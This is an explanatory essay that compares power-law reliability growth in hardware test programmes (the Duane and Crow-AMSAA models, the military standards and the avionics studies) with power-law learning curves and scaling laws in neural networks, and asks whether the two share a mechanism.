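# Power-law reliability growth in hardware and power-law learning curves in neural networks

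## What the two kinds of curve measure

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers run the system until it fails, find the cause and change the design. J. T. Duane of General Electric reported in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964) that several quite different mechanical and electromechanical systems had improved at much the same pace during development. Each system's failure rate fell roughly as a power of its accumulated test time.

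A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. With more examples, the network usually makes fewer errors on new cases, and this decline also often follows a power law. Researchers plot it as a learning curve, a term Duane used in his title. He chose the name because the basic process is one of "learning through failures", a phrase quoted in RIAC's *Reliability Growth*, a fact sheet from a US defence information centre. It is less clear whether a neural network learns in a similar sense, and the two curves may be alike only in shape.

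### Testing, failing and fixing

Defence engineers call their working method "test, analyse and fix". As the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) describes it, they run the system, trace each failure to its root cause, and change the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedure. They then test again to check whether the change worked and whether it introduced new failures.

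Engineers test hardware to find its failure modes. A failure mode is one distinct way a system can fail, and each has its own rate of occurrence. For example, a seal might leak every 200 hours and a connector might work loose every 5,000. *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a US Department of Defense handbook for weapons programmes, distinguishes repairs from fixes. Replacing the seal with an identical one is a repair, and the system will leak as often as before. Redesigning the seal is a fix, and only fixes produce reliability growth. A fix rarely eliminates a failure mode completely, and the fraction by which it reduces the failure mode's rate is called its fix effectiveness.

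Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures, in hours, miles, firings or another suitable unit. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. If engineers fixed every failure immediately, a plot of failure intensity would be a descending staircase, level between fixes and one step lower after each. The largest drops tend to come early because failure modes with high rates appear first, as the National Research Council explains, and removing them lowers failure intensity the most. Duane's smooth curve approximates this staircase.

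The system's reliability has two measures, the cumulative and the instantaneous MTBF (mean time between failures), and they can differ a good deal. *Duane plots*, by the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a 1,500-hour test with failures at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The cumulative MTBF is total time divided by total failures, which is 187.5 hours here. It still counts the failures of early designs that no longer exist. The instantaneous MTBF is the inverse of the current failure intensity. NIST estimates it at 333 hours, which is higher because the system improved during the test. Such estimates are imprecise, and for a similar test with ten failures, NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives an MTBF of 310 hours with an 80 per cent confidence interval of 158 to 549 hours.

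### Duane's relation

Nobody can read the instantaneous figure directly off a list of failure times. It takes some assumption about how the failure intensity fell, and Duane's relation supplies one. Write T for the cumulative test time and N for the number of failures so far. Then

cumulative failure rate = N/T = K·T^(−α)

where K is a constant that reflects how unreliable the system was at the start, and α is the growth exponent. Multiplying by T gives N = K·T^(1−α). The rate at which failures arrive at time T is the derivative of this:

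failure intensity = dN/dT = (1 − α)·K·T^(−α)

The failure intensity is thus always 1 − α times the cumulative failure rate, and the instantaneous MTBF is the cumulative MTBF divided by 1 − α. In NIST's example α is 0.437, and 187.5 divided by 0.563 gives the 333 hours. (Larry Crow later gave the relation a statistical footing, now called the Crow-AMSAA model.)

Taken literally, the relation gives an infinite failure rate at T = 0 and endless improvement as T grows. SARS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British manual for defence systems, acknowledges both problems but defends the relation on practical grounds. Early results scatter so much that the start hardly matters, and growth often does not level off for several thousand hours, if at all. That reasoning is reasonable for planning a development test, but it does not help predict what happens after a million hours.

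### The learning curve of a neural network

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define a learning curve as the expected loss on new data as a function of the number of training examples, n. Loss is a score for how wrong the model's answers are; the share of wrong answers is one such score. The usual formula is

error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here b is the data exponent, a sets the scale, and c is the error floor, which the error approaches but does not go below as n grows. Mislabelled examples can cause a floor, and so can outcomes that the input does not fully determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same formula with model size or the amount of computation in place of n.

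Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured such a curve in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They took nested subsets of a training set, each about twice the size of the last, trained models on each subset, and scored them all on the same held-out data. Each point therefore comes from a separately trained model, whereas Duane's cumulative failure rate includes the whole history of one changing system. The proper counterpart of a learning curve's error is the failure intensity, the system's current rate of failure.

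"Learning curve" often also refers to a plot of a single model's error during training against the number of passes through the data or update steps. Viering and Loog call that plot a training curve. A model's training curve and learning curve can have different shapes.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Taking logarithms turns Duane's relation into log(failure rate) = log K − α·log T, which is a straight line with slope −α. Every tenfold increase in test time, whether from 10 hours to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000, divides the failure rate by the same factor, 10^α, which is about 2.5 when α is 0.4. Engineers usually plot the cumulative MTBF instead, so that the line rises with slope α, and call the result a Duane plot.

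An exponential, by contrast, runs almost level and then falls ever more steeply when both axes are logarithmic. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes the curve as breaking off. Suppose a failure rate fell as e^(−T/1,000), with T in hours. It would be down by about 10 per cent after 100 hours and by 63 per cent after 1,000 hours, and after 10,000 hours it would be less than a twenty-thousandth of its initial value. The curve becomes a straight line only if the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is linear.

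A floor bends the line the other way, towards the horizontal. Only the error above the floor follows a straight line, and only over a middle range of data, as Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. With very little data the model can do no better than guess, and with a great deal it reaches the floor. Estimating the exponent therefore requires estimating the floor as well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a fit to six language models of the Pythia family, with model size on the horizontal axis, in which leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

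Duane plots tend to make reliability growth look closer to a straight line than it is. Each point averages over all the hours since testing began, and the logarithmic time axis compresses the later hours, so a change in reliability late in the programme barely moves the plot. SARS advises engineers to watch a moving average alongside it.

### The price of a tenfold improvement

If test time grows by a factor r, Duane's relation multiplies the failure rate by r^(−α), so reducing the failure rate to one tenth requires r = 10^(1/α). The same calculation applies to the error above the floor, with b in place of α. Halving either quantity requires a factor of 2^(1/exponent).

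| Exponent | Source of the value | To halve | To cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.4 | SARS's planning value for a well-run test programme | 5.7 times the test time | 316 times |
| b = 0.35 | steep end of the usual range in Hestness and colleagues | 7.2 times the data | 720 times |
| b = 0.07 | shallow end of that range | 20,000 times the data | about 2 × 10^14 times |

A system that has been tested for 1,000 hours would need 316,000 hours of testing in total to become ten times as reliable, which would take 36 years on a single unit. A programme can finish sooner by testing many units at once, but the total number of hours stays the same.

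In a worked example in SARS, with α at 0.4 and a starting point of 100 hours, 9,000 test hours raise the MTBF from 60 hours to 600. The 60 is a cumulative MTBF and the 600 is an instantaneous one. The instantaneous MTBF at the start was already 60/0.6 = 100 hours, so the real improvement is sixfold, which requires about 88 times as much testing (6^(1/0.4)). Comparing 60 with 600 directly makes it seem that a tenfold gain takes only 90 times as much testing, far less than it really does. The result is also sensitive to α. At α = 0.41, the required test time falls from 9,000 hours to 7,600.

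For a neural network, the power law applies only to the part of the error above the floor. If a model errs on 10 per cent of cases and the floor is 4 per cent, a tenfold cut in the part above the floor lowers the total error to 4.6 per cent. No amount of further data would lower it to 1 per cent, because that is below the floor.

Ultra-high reliability means failure rates of around one in a billion hours, too low for ordinary testing to observe. Getting there from one failure in 1,000 hours takes six tenfold reductions, which at α = 0.4 together multiply the test time by 10^15. If the process Duane's relation describes were the only way to reach such rates, nobody could reach them.

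### Four questions

"The same kind of process" could mean several things, and the evidence may support only some of them, so it helps to ask four separate questions.

1. **Do the two curves share a formula?** With c at zero, a·n^(−b) is Duane's relation in other letters. But fits of learning curves usually need a floor, and Duane's relation has none. Both formulas have rivals, too. Viering and Loog find that no single form suits all learning curves and rate the power law as no more than a good candidate. On the hardware side, Jones, in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that most test records fit a burst of early failures followed by a constant failure rate.

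2. **Do they share a mechanism?** A shared formula would not settle this. Novikov derives the same power law from three different causes: learners that improve at different speeds, situations that occur with different frequencies, and components of an error that shrink at different rates during optimisation. He concludes that the shape of a curve cannot reveal what goes on inside the learner. For hardware the natural candidate is the order in which failure modes surface, the frequent ones first. To carry that over to neural networks, one would have to show that their errors also consist of rarer and rarer cases, and that a training update does to such a case roughly what a fix does to a failure mode.

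3. **Does the horizontal axis mean the same thing?** Novikov insists that calling a curve exponential or a power law is meaningless until one has specified the quantity on this axis. In his analysis a model's error can fall exponentially with the number of update steps and as a power of the number of examples. Test hours and training examples are not obviously the same currency. In NIST's test, 1,500 hours gave the engineers eight failures to learn from, whereas in ordinary supervised training every example comes with its correct answer. The choice changes the exponent as well. Since N grows as T^(1−α), failure intensity falls as N to the power −α/(1−α). A system with a growth exponent of 0.4 against hours has one of 0.67 against failures, and a tenfold improvement costs it 316 times the hours but only 32 times the failures.

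4. **Do they behave alike far out?** Two curves can run together over the range that anyone has measured and part beyond it. Learning curves have their error floor. The Department of Defense recognises a hardware counterpart in the growth potential, the highest MTBF that a given test-and-fix policy can reach with unlimited testing, although nothing in Duane's relation corresponds to it. The National Research Council's panel declined to support forecasts from reliability growth models without a comprehensive validation, and expected that validation would show them failing beyond the very near future. For ultra-high reliability this question counts most, since a failure rate of one in a billion hours lies far beyond the end of any test record.

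## Evidence from hardware test programmes

### Duane's five systems

According to SARS, Duane based his relation on failure records from five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. He described the pattern in a company report in 1962 and published it two years later. *Reliability Growth Testing Effectiveness* (MacDiarmid and Morris, 1984), a review for the US Air Force, reproduces his log-log graph of cumulative failure rate against cumulative operating hours. The points for each system fall close to a straight line.

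Later tables for the same kinds of equipment show less uniform rates of improvement than Duane reported. One table, which MacDiarmid and Morris take from a survey by G. R. Herd, gives growth exponents of 0.49 for hydro-mechanical devices, 0.39 for aircraft generators and 0.35 for jet engines. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software company's manual, gives 0.60 for a complex hydro-mechanical system. A tenfold improvement takes 46 times the test time at an exponent of 0.60 and 720 times at 0.35, although lines with these slopes look similar on a graph.

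All five systems came from one company, and its engineers were improving them. Duane expected the relation to hold for as long as such work continued. The condition is sensible, but it makes the relation hard to refute, since anyone can explain a flattening line by saying that the engineers had stopped improving the system.

### How the plot became a standard

The relation reached a wider audience in 1968, when E. O. Codier presented it at a reliability symposium and replaced the failure rate on the vertical axis with cumulative MTBF. It soon spread beyond aerospace. *Do a Duane*, a 1976 article by Hill for Royal Navy engineers, plotted the defects of a prototype diesel generator. Hill estimated an instantaneous MTBF of about 1,100 hours after 4,000 hours of testing. He extended the line to predict that reaching an MTBF of 5,000 hours would take a total of 30,000 hours of testing, which implies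 a growth exponent of about 0.75. But he left four defects off the plot because they came from two causes that nobody had remedied when they first appeared. As he acknowledged, his line shows the growth that prompt and successful fixes would have produced.

Between 1977 and 1981, a series of US military standards adopted the relation, as MacDiarmid and Morris describe. The first, MIL-STD-2068, covered naval aircraft equipment and required contractors to plot cumulative reliability against test time. Unlike Hill, contractors could not remove past failures from this plot, but the standard also called for a second curve that discounted failures with an accepted fix.

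MIL-STD-1635, for naval electronics, followed in 1978. It made Duane's relation the default model and gave 0.3 to 0.6 as the probable range of the growth exponent. A contractor's programme was on course if its points on a logarithmic plot lay on or above the planned line, or if they lay lower but a straight line through them would still reach the required MTBF in time.

In 1980 a Department of Defense directive required reliability growth during full-scale development, with intermediate targets. MIL-STD-785B, from the same year, required contractors to choose a growth model and a growth rate in advance and justify both. In 1981 the handbook MIL-HDBK-189 recommended Crow's version of the model for tracking reliability growth. The Department of Defense reissued the handbook in 2009 and 2011, and the 2011 edition is for guidance only.

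### Crow's statistical model

Duane's relation leaves out chance. Two identical systems on identical tests would fail at different times, and the relation gives no way to tell whether a rising plot reflects better reliability or luck. Larry Crow supplied the missing part in 1974 while working at the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), which is why engineers call the result the Crow-AMSAA model. He treated failures as random events whose intensity at cumulative test time T is

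failure intensity = λβT^(β−1)

The expected number of failures up to time T is then λT^β. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The expected number matches Duane's relation, with λ = K and β = 1 − α. Reliability grows if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and deteriorates if β is above 1.

Crow estimated λ and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed failure times most probable. Suppose n failures occur at times t_1 to t_n and the test stops at T. The logarithm of their probability density is

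n·ln λ + n·ln β + (β − 1)·Σ ln t_i − λT^β

At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to λ and β are both zero. The first condition gives

λ̂ = n/T^β̂

so the expected number of failures at the end of the test equals the actual number. Substituting this into the second condition gives

β̂ = n / Σ ln(T/t_i)

Each term ln(T/t_i) is large for an early failure and close to zero for a late one. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the terms average about 1, so β̂ is also close to 1. If failures cluster early, the average is higher and β̂ is lower.

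For example, suppose a test stops at 1,000 hours after failures at 5, 40, 120, 300 and 700 hours. The natural logarithms of 1,000 divided by each failure time are 5.30, 3.22, 2.12, 1.20 and 0.36, and their sum is 12.20. So β̂ is 5/12.20 = 0.41, the growth exponent is 0.59, and λ̂ is 5/1,000^0.41 = 0.29. The current failure intensity is β̂ times the cumulative rate of 5 failures per 1,000 hours, or 0.00205 per hour. Its inverse, the current MTBF, is about 490 hours, compared with a cumulative MTBF of 200 hours.

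These estimates are very uncertain. Under Crow's model, 2β·Σ ln(T/t_i) follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With ten degrees of freedom, 90 per cent of that distribution lies between 3.94 and 18.31. Dividing both limits by 2 × 12.20 gives a 90 per cent interval for β of 0.16 to 0.75. The interval excludes 1, so the system probably did improve. But the growth exponent could be anything from 0.25 to 0.84, so a tenfold improvement could take from 16 to 10,000 times the test time.

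To correct for bias, NIST recommends replacing n with n − 1 in the formula for β̂. In this example, the correction lowers β̂ to 0.33 and raises the estimate of the current MTBF to 610 hours. NIST's uncertainty formula then gives an 80 per cent interval for the MTBF of about 220 to 1,380 hours.

Like Duane's curve, the model uses a smooth decline in failure intensity to represent the separate drops that follow each fix. The National Research Council objects to this on theoretical grounds, because in the model failure intensity falls during a test even if nobody changes the design. Once testing stops, the model holds the intensity at its last value, so the 490 hours in the example is an estimate for a system whose design stays the same.

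Crow's model allows analysts to test statistically whether a record fits it. *A Comparative Study of Models for Reliability Growth* (Braun and Paine, 1977) applied such tests to 52 failures of a complex electronic system. It compared Crow's model with two of Braun's, in which failure intensity changes only when a failure occurs. The tests rejected none of the three, so a record of this length did not settle whether test time or the number of failures belongs on the horizontal axis. A learning curve avoids this ambiguity because the researcher sets the number of training examples.

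Braun and Paine also checked the models' predictions. Duane's relation predicted the cumulative MTBF better than the other models did, but they were better at predicting the gaps between failures. When Braun and Paine averaged the gaps in groups of three to reduce noise, no model predicted better than the plain average of all the gaps. They had fitted the models to the whole record, including the failures they then predicted, so a real forecast would probably have been less accurate.

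### The range of growth exponents

NIST gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for industrial improvement tests, the same range as in MIL-STD-1635. In Herd's table of development tests on thirteen kinds of hardware, the values run from 0.29, for a modem, to 0.49. *Reliability Growth Prediction* (Gates, Gibson and McLain, 1986), a study for the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, gives the widest range, 0.1 to 0.7, and describes these values as the limits of past experience.

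Much of the variation reflects the kind of programme. MacDiarmid and Morris summarise typical values as follows.

| Kind of programme | Typical growth exponent | Increase in cumulative time needed to double the MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| Development testing | 0.41 | 5.4 times |
| Service use under a reliability improvement warranty | 0.18 | 47 times |
| Improvement programme for equipment in service | 0.15 | 102 times |
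| Ordinary service experience | 0.05 | about a million times |

Individual results vary widely around these values. For development work on one large electronic system, Herd found a mean exponent of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Among fifteen kinds of electronic equipment in service, exponents ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and two kinds became less reliable.

J. E. Green, who studied military electronics at Britain's Royal Radar Establishment, took a high exponent as a sign that the organisation was working hard to find and remove the causes of failure. A high exponent does not imply a good product, and an excellent design might have an exponent close to zero because it would leave little to fix. Codier found higher exponents for analogue hardware than for digital, and also for immature equipment and under severe test conditions. MacDiarmid and Morris attribute the upper limit on the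 exponent to the time engineers need to find a failure, analyse it and install a fix.

The growth exponent therefore depends on the initial design, the severity of the test, the effort of the staff and any regularity in how failure modes surface. If a growth exponent and a data exponent were both 0.4, the match would be weak evidence that the two processes are alike, because a different manager or test chamber could have changed the growth exponent.

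### Thirty pieces of avionics

Contractors had to state a growth exponent before testing began but had no sound method for choosing one, so Gates and colleagues set out to develop one. Their employer, The Analytic Sciences Corporation, had advised several Air Force programmes and held the original failure records. The team chose not to use published Duane plots because they could not tell which failures the original analysts had screened out.

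Their data covered nine avionics systems, made up of thirty separately replaceable units. Seven of the systems belonged to a new bombing and navigation suite for the B-52 bomber, with a target of 2,400 test hours for each unit. The other two were a radio navigation set, in versions from three competing manufacturers, and a Doppler navigation system, in versions from two. The records gave the time of each failure, whether the same failure mode had appeared before, and whether the cause was design, manufacturing or chance.

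Gates and colleagues concluded that the Duane and Crow-AMSAA models both fitted the data reasonably well, but their detailed results are less favourable. The Duane model accounted for more than 75 per cent of the variation in only about half of the units with at least five failures. The Crow-AMSAA model fitted six units well and another eight marginally. Units with a good Duane fit had growth exponents from 0.10 to 0.64.

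Even the good fits are partly a result of the averaging in a Duane plot. Gates and colleagues therefore also divided each test into intervals and compared the MTBF in each interval with the model's instantaneous MTBF. For units that Duane's relation fitted, the average error was below 25 per cent for the cumulative MTBF but roughly 30 to 90 per cent for the interval MTBF. The interval MTBF is a better measure of how reliable the equipment was at a given point in the test.

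The next step was to explain why some units had steeper slopes than others. Gates and colleagues tried combinations of equipment and programme characteristics, such as complexity, maturity, spending on reliability and quality control. No combination explained more than half of the variation in the growth exponent. They then added the time of the first failure and found an equation that explained over 87 per cent:

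α = 0.00019 × total test hours − 0.0028 × hours to first failure

For a 2,400-hour test, the equation gives a growth exponent of 0.43 if the first failure comes at 10 hours and 0.18 if it comes at 100 hours. An early first failure starts the Duane plot at a low MTBF, which leaves it further to climb. But the time of a single failure is largely a matter of luck, and nobody knows it before the test begins. (The equation also has no constant term, which can inflate the percentage of variation explained.)

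Planners also needed a starting point for the line, and they usually set the initial MTBF at 10 per cent of the value predicted from the parts list using a standard handbook. Gates and colleagues show how much the result then depends on the hour at which the line begins, using a system with a predicted MTBF of 100 hours, an initial MTBF of 10 hours and a growth exponent of 0.5. After 2,000 hours of testing, the MTBF is 447 hours if the line begins at hour 1 and 45 hours if it begins at hour 100. Starting points in published plots ranged from hour 1 to hour 100.

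In the study, growth exponents averaged about 0.5 for units in test programmes designed to provoke failures and about 0.35 for those in tests that simulated ordinary missions. The authors extrapolated that a gentle test would give about 0.2. Mature equipment showed little or no growth. These averages can help with a rough plan, but individual results varied too much for a reliable prediction about any one piece of equipment.

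### Growth that comes from the plotting

A Duane plot can rise steadily while a system stays the same. Suppose faulty parts and assembly mistakes cause ten failures in a system's first 100 hours, and the system then fails exactly once every 100 hours. The plot keeps rising after hour 100 even though the system does not improve.

| Cumulative hours | Cumulative failures | Cumulative MTBF (hours) | Actual MTBF from then on (hours) |
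|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 200 | 11 | 18 | 100 |
| 400 | 13 | 31 | 100 |
| 700 | 16 | 44 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 53 | 100 |

The cumulative MTBF rises more than fivefold because the ten early failures are averaged over more and more hours. If an engineer plots a point every 100 hours on logarithmic axes, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.71 and accounts for 99 per cent of the variation. Duane's formula then gives an instantaneous MTBF of about 180 hours at hour 1,000. Extending the line gives about 950 hours at hour 10,000, although the system would still be failing every 100 hours.

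Gates and colleagues construct a similar case with five early failures instead of ten and obtain a slope of 0.43, close to the average for real development programmes. They warn that a straight Duane plot is weak evidence for the model, especially when the plot includes fewer than fifteen failures.

Crow's method estimates the current MTBF in the example more accurately. If the ten early failures are evenly spaced, β̂ is 0.52 and the estimated current MTBF is 101 hours, which is almost exactly right. But the model assumes that the failure rate will keep falling, so it forecasts an MTBF of about 300 hours at hour 10,000. A fit that estimates the current MTBF accurately can therefore still give a wrong forecast.

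Real records contain similar patterns. In the avionics study, an interface to the aircraft's radars had a growth exponent of 0.59, and the fitted line explained 98.6 per cent of the variation. The unit's cumulative MTBF rose from 5 hours to 167. But a single design defect caused its first seven failures, all within 219 hours, and then did not recur. The unit failed about every 31 hours up to that point and about every 285 hours afterwards. One defect accounts for most of the improvement, and cumulative averaging turned this single step into a nearly perfect power law. The close fit is therefore not evidence of a long series of ever rarer failure modes.

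In many of these programmes, engineers barely changed the hardware under test. They worked to a deadline, usually about six months, and could not stop a test to analyse every failure, so they repaired the unit and restarted it while others looked for the cause. Gates and colleagues report that fixes reached the test units several hundred hours later at best, and often had to wait for production. The plots still rose, and one explanation they quote is that the weakest part of a unit fails first and its replacement is almost certain to be better, so each repair improves that unit but not the next one off the production line.

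Hill plotted the failures of seven evaporators in ordinary service on a ship over 47 days at sea, while the crew repaired whatever broke. The cumulative MTBF rose from 52 hours to 398, a slope of about 0.6 between the first and last points. Hill remarked that many engineers would recognise the pattern from machinery after a period of dockyard work. As far as his account shows, the crew repaired the evaporators without redesigning them, yet the slope is as steep as that of a vigorous development programme.

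The military standard MIL-STD-785B, which MacDiarmid and Morris quote, distinguishes the apparent growth that comes from removing weak parts from the test units from the step-like growth that design corrections produce. Only growth from design corrections carries over to production. Separating the two requires a record of when each fix went into each unit, which Gates and colleagues generally lacked. The historical slopes therefore mix redesign with repair in unknown proportions, and only redesign is a plausible counterpart to what a neural network learns from more data.

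### A burst of early failures and a floor

Jones argues that the pattern in the constructed example is typical of real tests. If a group of failures occurs early and none follow, the cumulative failure rate falls as 1/t, which is an exponent of 1 and the steepest decline possible. Later failures at a constant rate make the decline shallower. An ordinary growth exponent of 0.5 could therefore result from a brief burst of early failures followed by a long period with no growth.

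To test this, Jones took fourteen sets of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks. He subtracted each set's final cumulative failure rate from its earlier cumulative rates and fitted a power law to the remainder. In nine sets the exponent was between 0.93 and 1.18, close to the 1 that a burst of failures followed by a constant rate would give. In four sets the failure rate had risen. The period of rapid decline typically ended after about six failures.

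However, the method favours Jones's conclusion, because subtracting the final value forces the remainder to zero at the end of the record, which steepens the fitted line. The choice of floor also largely determines the exponent. Using the first five failures in a 56-failure record of Crow's, Jones gets an exponent of 0.55 with no floor and 1.23 with a floor of 0.22 failures per hour. He then adjusts the floor until the exponent is almost exactly 1. In the same record, the first ten failures take 56 hours and the next forty take 309. A nearly constant rate and a power law with a growth exponent of 0.14 both describe this well. Jones shows that a floor is compatible with most of the records, but not that the power law is wrong.

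A second argument for a floor comes from the causes of failures. Gates and colleagues recommend replacing Duane's relation for prediction with a model that IBM had developed in the 1960s. It assumes that some failures are random and no redesign will prevent them, while the rest come from a fixed number of correctable defects:

failure intensity = F + D·q·e^(−qt)

Here F is the constant rate of random failures, D is the number of correctable defects at the start, and q is the rate at which each defect comes to light. The failure rate from correctable defects falls exponentially, and the total levels off at F. Only two of the avionics systems had revealed enough correctable defects for the authors to fit this curve. For one of them, they estimated 32 correctable defects at the start and a random failure about every 46 hours. On those figures, correcting every defect would have reduced the initial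 failure intensity by less than 40 per cent.

This fit also has a weakness, because Gates and colleagues counted only the first appearance of each correctable defect. Their curve shows how quickly testing revealed defects, and treating it as reliability growth means assuming that engineers would then remove them. Green found the same exponential pattern in complex airborne radar, where severe testing revealed about 90 per cent of the systematic defects within 1,000 hours. MacDiarmid and Morris point out that an exponential is mathematically incompatible with Duane's relation. They suggest that Duane plots look different because they also include random failures, wear and repeats of defects that were not fully fixed.

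The largest comparison of models in this literature is a 1975 Hughes Aircraft study, which fitted six models to 270 data sets. MacDiarmid and Morris report that Duane's relation was rarely the best but fitted tolerably in almost every case. The main exception was airborne equipment in service, where its average error was 68 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for an exponential model. One would expect a flexible curve with two adjustable constants to fit heavily averaged data this well, so the results do not show that the power law is the true shape.

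Fitted learning curves usually include an error floor, so hardware curves would be closer to them in general form if they also had a floor. But the part of the hardware curve above the floor might then be exponential or a short burst, in which case the two would be alike only in falling steeply and then levelling off. Records with five to fifty failures are seldom enough to distinguish these possibilities.

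### Planning, tracking and forecasting

The National Research Council's panel judged reliability growth models separately for each of their three uses, because a model can be adequate for one use but not another.

The panel accepted them for planning, provided the assumed values were achievable in practice. Before development begins, engineers know too little about the system for any method to be clearly superior, but they still have to budget for test hours. The panel suggested taking β from similarly structured systems that had already been tested, but could not establish whether programmes commonly did so.

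The panel was more qualified in its approval of tracking, in which engineers use a model to combine results from several tests into an estimate of current reliability. It accepted this use provided that engineers check the model's assumptions. One common assumption is that only the design changes between tests. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what fails and then test it in the heat, its measured reliability may fall even though the design has improved. The panel also thought that many programmes used the models only to fit curves, and it doubted that the models would then be clearly better than ordinary regression.

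The panel refused to support unvalidated forecasts partly because extrapolation demands more of a model than describing existing data does. It also considered test hours alone a poor predictor of reliability in many cases. The avionics study and the constructed example above support the panel's judgement, because in both, a good fit to the cumulative record gave little assurance about the equipment's failure rate at a given moment, let alone years later.

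Defenders of the models can reply that planners need some curve to decide how many prototypes to build, how long to test them and what MTBF to expect at each stage. If planners waited for a validated theory, they would have to make these decisions without a guide. The panel largely agreed. The Pentagon's director of operational testing requires every programme's test plan to include a growth curve, and the panel called this requirement "eminently reasonable". The curve gives managers a series of targets, and a large shortfall can trigger a review while there is still time to change the design.

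But the curve does not have to follow a power law. The director lets each programme choose its method, and since 2011 the Army's default has been a planning model built on individual failure modes. Its inputs include the share of the initial failure rate that engineers intend to address, the average effectiveness of fixes and the delay before fixes go in. The panel remarked that a programme with a general sense of its available test time could draw a suitable smooth curve by eye. The long use of Duane's relation in planning is therefore little evidence that failure rates follow it.

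## Evidence from training experiments

Training experiments avoid several weaknesses of the hardware record. Researchers score each model on thousands of unseen cases instead of estimating its quality from a dozen failures, and they don't plot cumulative averages, which smooth the line. A power law found this way is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the plotting.

### How researchers measure a learning curve

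A learning-curve experiment needs training sets that differ in size but are otherwise alike. Hestness and colleagues therefore shuffled each full training set before dividing it into nested subsets, so that a subset with 0.1 per cent of the data would resemble the whole. The largest subset was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. The held-out validation set shared no examples with any subset, so a model could not score well by memorising its training data.

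They also tuned a model for each subset, because a network with few parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is too small to make full use of a large training set, and a training procedure that works on a small set may work badly on a large one. At each size they tried networks with different numbers of parameters, and usually different training settings, and kept the best. The whole study took roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time.

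The exponent depends on whether the network's size is tuned to the amount of data. On a translation task, two networks of fixed size had data exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, and their learning curves levelled off towards a floor. When the network grew with the data, on the same task and dataset, the power law lasted longer but was much shallower, with an exponent of 0.128.

Tuning also makes the curves straighter. When the error of some language models rose above the line on the largest subsets, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor settings and searched further, which usually closed much of the gap. The power law therefore describes the best model that a thorough search can find. Similarly, Duane expected his relation to hold only while engineers kept working on the system.

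### Four domains in 2017

Hestness and colleagues ran this experiment in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For language they measured cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Cross-entropy is close to zero when p is close to 1 and rises as p falls.

| Task | Measure of error | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
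| Translation, German to English | share of wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 |
| Predicting the next word | cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| Classifying images | correct label is not the first guess | 0.309 |
| Classifying images | correct label is not among the first five guesses | 0.488 |
| Transcribing speech | share of wrong characters | 0.299 |

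"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (Hestness et al., 2017) reports that error falls as a power of training set size, with an exponent usually between 0.07 and 0.35 in magnitude. Earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, so error in real networks fell more slowly with additional data than theorists expected.

The two rows for images come from the same networks and pictures and differ only in the definition of an error. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,700 times the data under the strict definition and about 110 times under the lenient one. The exponent therefore depends on the definition of failure as well as on the system.

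The power law held only in the middle region, between the error rate of guessing and a floor, the lowest error the task allows. Image networks needed about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 classes before they beat guessing, and the researchers reached the floor only on toy problems. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million leveled off at around 860 hours, so a plateau can reflect the size of the network rather than a limit of the task.

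Better models moved the curve down without making it steeper. Two different network designs for predicting words had exponents within about 1 per cent of each other. In character prediction, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) cut the error by about 5 per cent and left the slope almost unchanged. At that slope, getting the same improvement from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data, whatever the starting amount. In hardware, by contrast, a more vigorous programme is supposed to raise the growth exponent.

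### Data exponents for language models

Later studies of language models used far more text. Their subjects were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. For large models that stopped training before they began to memorise, they fitted

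loss = (n_c/n)^0.095

where loss is cross-entropy on unseen text, n is the number of tokens and n_c is a constant. Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 per cent. The formula has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor. They trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens and fitted

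loss = E + A/N^a + B/n^b

Here E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text, the second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Their data exponent, b, was about 0.28 and applies only to the third term. That term covers both the limited sample of text and the limited number of updates, so it does not separate these two quantities, which Novikov insists on keeping apart.

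The values 0.095 and 0.28 can be consistent with each other. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals the exponent b multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. If that share is one third, a data exponent of 0.28 gives a slope of 0.093. The slope shrinks as more data reduces the share, although the curve can look straight over a limited range.

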